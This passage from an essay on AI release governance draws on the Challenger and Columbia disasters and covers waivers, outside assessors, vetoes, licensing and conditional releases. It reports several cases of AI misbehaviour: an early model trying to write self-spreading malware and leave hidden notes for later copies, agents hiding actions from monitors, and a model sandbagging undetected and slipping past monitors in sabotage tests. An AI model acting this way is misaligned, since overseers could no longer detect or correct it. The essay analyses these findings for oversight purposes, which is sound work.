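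People who distrust the companies would instead object that a developer can avoid writing waivers by never recording a no. Anthropic's judgement on the research trend for Mythos Preview needed no waiver, because nobody had decided beforehand that faster progress would count as a failure. The rule would push companies towards more indicators like this, with no failure condition set in advance. To prevent that, the developer has to write down what counts as a no before it sees the results, and treat any later reinterpretation of a bad result as a waiver. Anthropic's explanation of the faster trend would then have served as the waiver, with a named person responsible for it.

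## Who should make the decision, and who can challenge it?

A reviewer's objection helps only if it reaches the people who make the final decision. When NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, the officials in charge didn't know that engineers had argued against launching the evening before. A rubber seal in one of the booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that people lower down had known about problems with the seal for years.

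### How NASA came to launch Challenger

Each booster joint had two rubber rings, the second as a backup. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. In 1980 NASA still put the joint on its Critical Items List in category 1R, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but that had a backup, even though the entry included a warning that the second ring might not seal. Managers accepted that the backup was unreliable only after more tests in 1982. In December of that year, NASA moved the joint to category 1, for parts without a dependable backup.

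NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver. An official signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers told the commission that its purpose was to let that shuttle fly, but the official denied this. Many people continued to believe that the backup worked, and some documents still listed the joint as category 1R long after the change.

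The designers had never expected hot gas to touch the rings. When rings came back burned, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, increased the amount of damage they would accept. They calculated that gas could eat at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. They approved further flights on that margin of about 5%. In July 1985 NASA made the seals a formal constraint on launches, and the booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

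On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official said he was appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. The engineer Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked, and someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol came back and recommended launching.

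Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. That evening its engineers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. Better use of the flight records would have strengthened their case. All four flights with joints below 65°F had heat damage or soot in the main booster joints, compared with three of about 20 warmer flights. But the people on the call mostly compared two damaged flights, which hid the pattern.

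Thiokol had something close to a veto, since NASA's official had said he would respect a recommendation not to launch. But the company's managers decided whether to use it, and NASA was their customer.

### What Columbia added

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers didn't pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had once again been expected to show that the situation was unsafe.

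The board also found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, which made it hard for them to challenge the programme. More than 3,000 of the shuttle's most critical parts had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would own the safety requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

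NASA's leaders faced a similar disagreement in 2006, when both the chief engineer and the head of safety said the shuttle Discovery wasn't ready because of the foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he had heard the objections, and he had to defend his decision in public.

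### Which lessons carry over to AI models

An AI developer can copy several things from this history. Whoever approves a release should see every open waiver and how many times each has been renewed. Safety staff shouldn't depend on a product team for their budget or promotion. And if people in a meeting start to demand proof that a model will cause harm, the chair should notice that the burden of proof has moved.

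The comparison with the Challenger launch has limits. Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail and why, whereas a tester who distrusts a model may have only a vague impression. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, but waiting doesn't fix a faulty model. A developer can also withdraw a model after release, while Challenger's crew had no comparable option.

A shuttle has a single moment of launch, but staff may use a model for weeks before anyone decides whether to release it. The Hugging Face break-in began during testing, so a person who could only veto releases could not have stopped it. The people at risk from a model may also have no connection to its developer, which is a reason to give outsiders some say in the decision.

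### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even internally.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It blamed most of the behaviour on the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, and said it had largely corrected this in later versions. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

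It is hard to say whether Apollo's advice changed anything, because Anthropic already knew about the fault. Anthropic also relied mainly on its own tests to conclude that the repair had worked. It would have been more convincing if Apollo had also assessed the version that customers would get. Still, readers learned that an outside group had objected, which they would not have if the contract had kept the advice secret.

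Anthropic tried a fuller form of review that autumn. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. They focused on Opus 4 and rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal team whose job is to test such arguments wrote one review, and METR wrote another. Both reviewers saw non-public evidence and accepted the overall rating, but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

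The reviews led Bowman and colleagues to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues rejected some of the criticism and published the report without waiting for everyone to agree, so readers could see that a dispute remained.

But the exercise couldn't test whether a reviewer can stop a release, because Anthropic published the report in late October, five months after releasing Opus 4. The reviewers had also worked with the authors through several drafts. That collaboration improves a document, but reviewers who have helped write an argument may find it harder to reject. Having reviewers form their own view of the risk first, as Google DeepMind's outside reviewers suggested, would reduce this problem.

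### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Reviewers can find more when they work inside a company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial in July and August 2026 for which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked the repairs. The public received a broad summary of the findings, and OpenAI received a 61-page report.

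In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered outside evaluators much more access in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

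METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI explained much of the change. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its threshold of a sustained doubling due to AI, because other causes contributed and many research tasks aren't well specified. But it gives outsiders a reason to question Anthropic if the company says the threshold is still far away.

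OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope |
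| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

Apollo's terms for publication, which thezvi quotes, are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post assessing GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

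The rules on talking to staff are much tighter. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an employee told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety check, Apollo could publish this only if it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirmed it, but it could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

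Critics therefore see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondered why they still had to. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but thezvi and Von Arx make similar complaints about access.

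OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. This fear could justify supervised computers and some redactions. It is a weaker reason for a company to choose which employees an assessor may interview, because employees already know the secrets and the assessor has agreed to protect them.

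The first phase should produce useful findings about OpenAI's models and tests, but it will reveal less about how the company makes decisions. Transluce hopes to use a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results affect releases.

### What employees said about commercial pressure

Employees can notice problems that outsiders don't know to ask about. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report, summarised in Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them thought the problems could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees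 of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared those executives would put profit before safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe and that Anthropic could slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that might delay releases. Neither reply directly addresses the complaint about executives, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios included no response from executives to the allegation about profit.

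Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but outsiders can't tell whether those sources work on safety or how many colleagues share their view. In a public letter in July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for regulating the pace of AI development, which gives some idea of how common concern is. They didn't ask for an immediate pause, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter isn't evidence of a revolt against management.

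Anthropic faces commercial pressure. It sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Yet its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced a delay in training the next model. A one-day rise can have many causes, but this one is some evidence that investors don't always punish caution.

### Who should be able to stop a release?

Suppose the developer's safety staff won't accept the model's vague requests for permission, but the head of product wants to release the model anyway. Whether it is released depends on how much power the safety staff and outsiders have.

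**Safety staff advise and the chief executive decides**, much as OpenAI's framework allows. The best argument for this is that somebody has to weigh the fault against the model's benefits, including those for safety, and take responsibility for the result. Safety staff may be poorly placed to judge how much customers need the product. The main danger is that the chief executive is also under the most pressure to release, and may never hear the advice in its original form. Sending every written objection to the board unedited would help with the second problem.

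**Safety staff hold a veto.** In this case the staff could block the model until engineers had fixed its requests for permission. They wouldn't have to persuade someone whose main concern is a launch date. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have this kind of power over waivers. However, people with a veto can become too cautious, because they will get more blame for a disaster than credit for a useful release. A company can also weaken the veto by appointing someone who rarely uses it. The company's board could reduce this risk by appointing the head of safety itself and requiring that it approve any dismissal.

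**Outsiders certify the model.** An outside certifier has no product to launch and can compare several developers. But if the developer chooses and pays the certifier, a lenient one may get more work. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

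A similar fund could pay for AI assessments, with someone other than the developer choosing the assessor. But judging a model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and few organisations can do it. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so any blind spot in its methods could affect both companies. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's.

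**The government licenses the model.** The developer would need official permission to release the model, and a refusal would have legal force. This is the only one of the four arrangements that can bind an unwilling company. Rivals would face the same tests, which would weaken the competitive argument against pausing.

Amodei has moved towards this position. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that in June Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In November, he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or testers licensed by those agencies would examine the model. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.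 Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and that a company would remain liable for harm even if it had complied. Without that liability, a company that passed the government's tests could avoid responsibility for anything they missed.

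Some critics think the plan gives officials too much power. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that large developers could shape the rules to keep out competitors. The technology investor David Sacks had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

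Le Pogam's worry about the regulator has a precedent in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and it failed to understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would have even more trouble hiring people who understand the newest systems. The concern about competition applies less to small companies, because the rules would cover only frontier models, but a new developer trying to reach the frontier could struggle with the costs.

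President Trump objects that strict rules would slow the United States and let China catch up. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months in most cases. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead if it stopped all progress, but it would use up less than that because researchers could continue with older models. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which he thinks would give American companies more time to be careful.

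Other critics think the plan requires too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If a law simply adopted current industry practice, a licence might reassure the public about models that are still dangerous. How well a licence protects the public therefore depends largely on who sets the thresholds and how often they revise them.

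A developer could combine some of these arrangements without waiting for legislation. It could let the head of safety stop any release or training run, and allow the chief executive to overrule the stop only in writing. The board and an outside assessor would receive both sides' reasons on the same day. The assessor would need the right to tell the public that the chief executive had overruled the head of safety, but not the power to block the model. If the head of safety stopped the hypothetical model, the head of product would have to persuade the chief executive to state in writing that users don't need to understand what they are approving.

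## What lies between releasing a model and holding it back?

The chief executive in the example has options between a full release and none. The developer could release the model to fewer people, without some of its functions, or for a limited time. An unresolved item can therefore change the form of a release as well as its date.

### Matching the restriction to the problem

A restriction helps only if it blocks the way the harm would happen.

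| Restriction | Kind of item it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users | A skill that is dangerous in the wrong hands | Outsiders may get in, and vetting users doesn't make the model behave better |
| Withheld functions | Unauthorised actions by a model with tools | The model becomes less useful |
| Stronger filters | Harmful requests that a classifier can recognise | They block some legitimate work |
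| Closer monitoring | Misbehaviour that staff can stop in time | Little help if a single action does irreversible harm |
| Time limit | A risk that may grow as people find new uses or attacks | Customers come to depend on the model |
| More testing | Doubt about whether a fault exists | It can't repair a known fault |

Restricting access to a model is hard. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on its first day, although Anthropic had meant it only for a few partners.

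A small release can also serve as a test, though it will probably miss rare faults. Suppose 200 users each give a model ten tasks a day for 30 days, for a total of 60,000. If a fault occurs in 1 task out of 10,000, the trial will almost certainly include some examples. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has only about a 6% chance of appearing in the trial, but after a general release with 10 million tasks a day, it would occur about ten times a day.

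Google also began with restricted access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, it had rolled out four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. A company may restrict a new model because of a safety concern or a shortage of computing power, so outsiders learn more from the restriction if the company says what would end it.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, encrypted weights and limited network access. It also said that government agencies and safety organisations would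 test the model.

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led test, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

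At that level, OpenAI wanted protection against two dangers: people using Astra for attacks, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

To limit misuse, Astra's developer trained the model to refuse more reliably and added classifiers and account monitoring. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone wouldn't be enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, so the classifiers and monitoring have to stop most of those successes.

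OpenAI relied first on the model's alignment to prevent unauthorised actions. It tested models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Classifiers provide a second layer of protection by checking Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they detect a possible problem, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

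OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in this second layer. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the monitors matter most if the alignment tests have missed something, and in that case nobody could count on the model to reveal its plans.

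The release began on 3 September. Different users received different things, according to OpenAI, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Users | Access |
|---|---|
| Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | First to receive the model |
| Paying ChatGPT users and API developers | Due to follow within days; the standard version refuses advanced cyber work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real |
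| A small group of testers | Advanced cyber functions |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work | Advanced cyber functions, after the testers |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | A version of the model's behaviour that refuses a broader range of cyber requests |

The unresolved item from August affected when OpenAI released the model and who could do what with it. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, and said this was more disruption than it ultimately intended. It planned to adjust the safeguards but gave no date.

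### One model released as two products

Anthropic similarly released the same weights as two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter blocks on Fable, the public version. It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Freedom Bunker reports that it again restricted Mythos to vetted organisations.

Releasing the model as two products means that a dangerous skill in one field doesn't keep the public from using it for everything else. But Fable can become dangerous if somebody finds a reliable way around its classifiers, and Mythos can if a vetted user misuses it or loses control of an account. Anthropic therefore needs a separate indicator for each, such as the severity of the worst known jailbreak for Fable and the number of suspicious requests from verified accounts for Mythos. Anyone who stole the weights would bypass both sets of restrictions.

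### Why a withheld model is still a risk

Holding a model back from customers prevents misuse by the public, but staff who keep testing or using it can still cause an accident like the Hugging Face break-in. Someone could also steal the weights, or the model could help build a more capable successor before anyone understood its faults.

Staff may be less protected than customers. OpenAI retested its older safeguards and concluded that the ones in its products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but the models involved were running without them. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

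A developer that withholds a model should therefore specify who may still use it and for what. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview from February, months before the public could use a model of that class. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models. Anthropic gave up much of the commercial benefit in that period while still running the risks of internal use.

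### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions. In a passage from his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so this delay didn't hold back a finished model. Press accounts of the restrictions differ, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) summarises this one as a delay to a model's release.

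Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller internal research continues.

Anthropic also restricted releases, but reports differ on how many. A CNN report carried by Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* and BusinessToday say the company postponed only some of them. According to BusinessToday, the hold will last until there are better systems for detecting and preventing misuse. Either way, customers keep the models they already have. A hold on general release also seems to allow a limited release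 to vetted users.

The remaining restriction concerns internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company calls the delay an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on alignment and security can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

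If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait, it may slow AI progress more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated both effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't cover whether six weeks of security work makes the model's weights harder to steal, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the delay.

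Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic did. The personal blog Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The post does accept that there was a delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus in October disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The disclosure is evidence of the delay, but it doesn't specify what would count as sufficient progress by January.

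### What a conditional release needs

A conditional release needs a written condition, an indicator that shows whether the model meets it, a named owner, an expiry date and a tested way to withdraw the model. "We'll release it carefully and keep an eye on it" isn't a condition, because nobody could tell whether the developer had met it.

The expiry date should end access automatically, so that anyone who wants the release to continue has to present evidence before then. With an ordinary review date, a busy committee can postpone the meeting and the release continues.

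The developer should also rehearse withdrawing the model. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and an agent could do a lot of damage in a day. The developer should measure the time between the order to stop and the model's last action, and check that the older model can take over. It should also find out what happens to unfinished jobs, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. A developer can't withdraw weights it has already published, so a conditional release makes sense only while the developer controls access.

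The hypothetical model still fails one item because it asks for permission so vaguely that users approve things they don't understand. This does little harm in a chat service without tools, so the developer could release that version generally. The release would include the cyber safeguards the developer has already tested, since it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the cyber threshold.

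The agent version could go to 200 users for a trial. When the model asks for permission, the user reads its description and picks from a list the action they think they are approving. Ordinary software then shows the exact action, such as the names of the files to be deleted, and the user confirms or cancels it. Comparing users' picks with the exact actions shows how often the model's descriptions mislead them, and the confirmation step limits the damage.

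| Requirement | The agent trial |
|---|---|
| Written condition | Users can identify the action from the model's description in at least 95% of risky requests |
| Indicator | Share of correct choices in a random sample of 300 requests |
| Owner | Head of the behaviour team |
| Expiry date | Day 60, when access ends unless the release committee renews it |
| Withdrawal | Switch all 200 users to the previous model; a rehearsal before the trial must take less than 15 minutes |

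If users really understood only 90% of the requests, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 95%, so the sample is large enough to catch a serious shortfall. The developer also needs a condition for ending the trial early. Here, a single risky action that bypasses the confirmation software would be enough, because that software makes the trial acceptable.

The head of safety could agree to this without accepting the model's vague requests, and the head of product would get a release and a clear target for the rest. But 200 users would be testing a model with a known fault, so the developer should tell them about the fault and get their agreement.

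### Do conditions become permanent exceptions?

Sceptics can object that a conditional release amounts to a waiver. Once customers depend on a model, switching it off angers them and costs money, while renewing the exception takes one signature. The engineers who promised a repair may have moved to the next model. Each month without an incident also makes the fault look less serious, as happened with the booster seals on NASA's space shuttle.

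An automatic expiry date keeps this from happening simply because nobody acts. The developer can also allow only one renewal, require new evidence for it, and have someone outside the product team approve it. Publishing the condition and the date would let customers and outside assessors notice if the developer missed them. A determined chief executive could still change the rules, but the change would then be a visible decision attributed to a named person.

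Some restrictions, however, should be permanent. Fable 5.1 needs its cyber classifiers for as long as its weights contain the skills they block, so it would make no sense to set a date for removing them. The developer should treat such a safeguard as part of the product and keep testing it. An expiry date suits a restriction that is needed only until a problem is fixed. For example, if users in the trial understood only 91% of the requests on day 60, the agent would go offline. The head of product could ask for the single renewal only after the engineers had changed how the model asks for permission.
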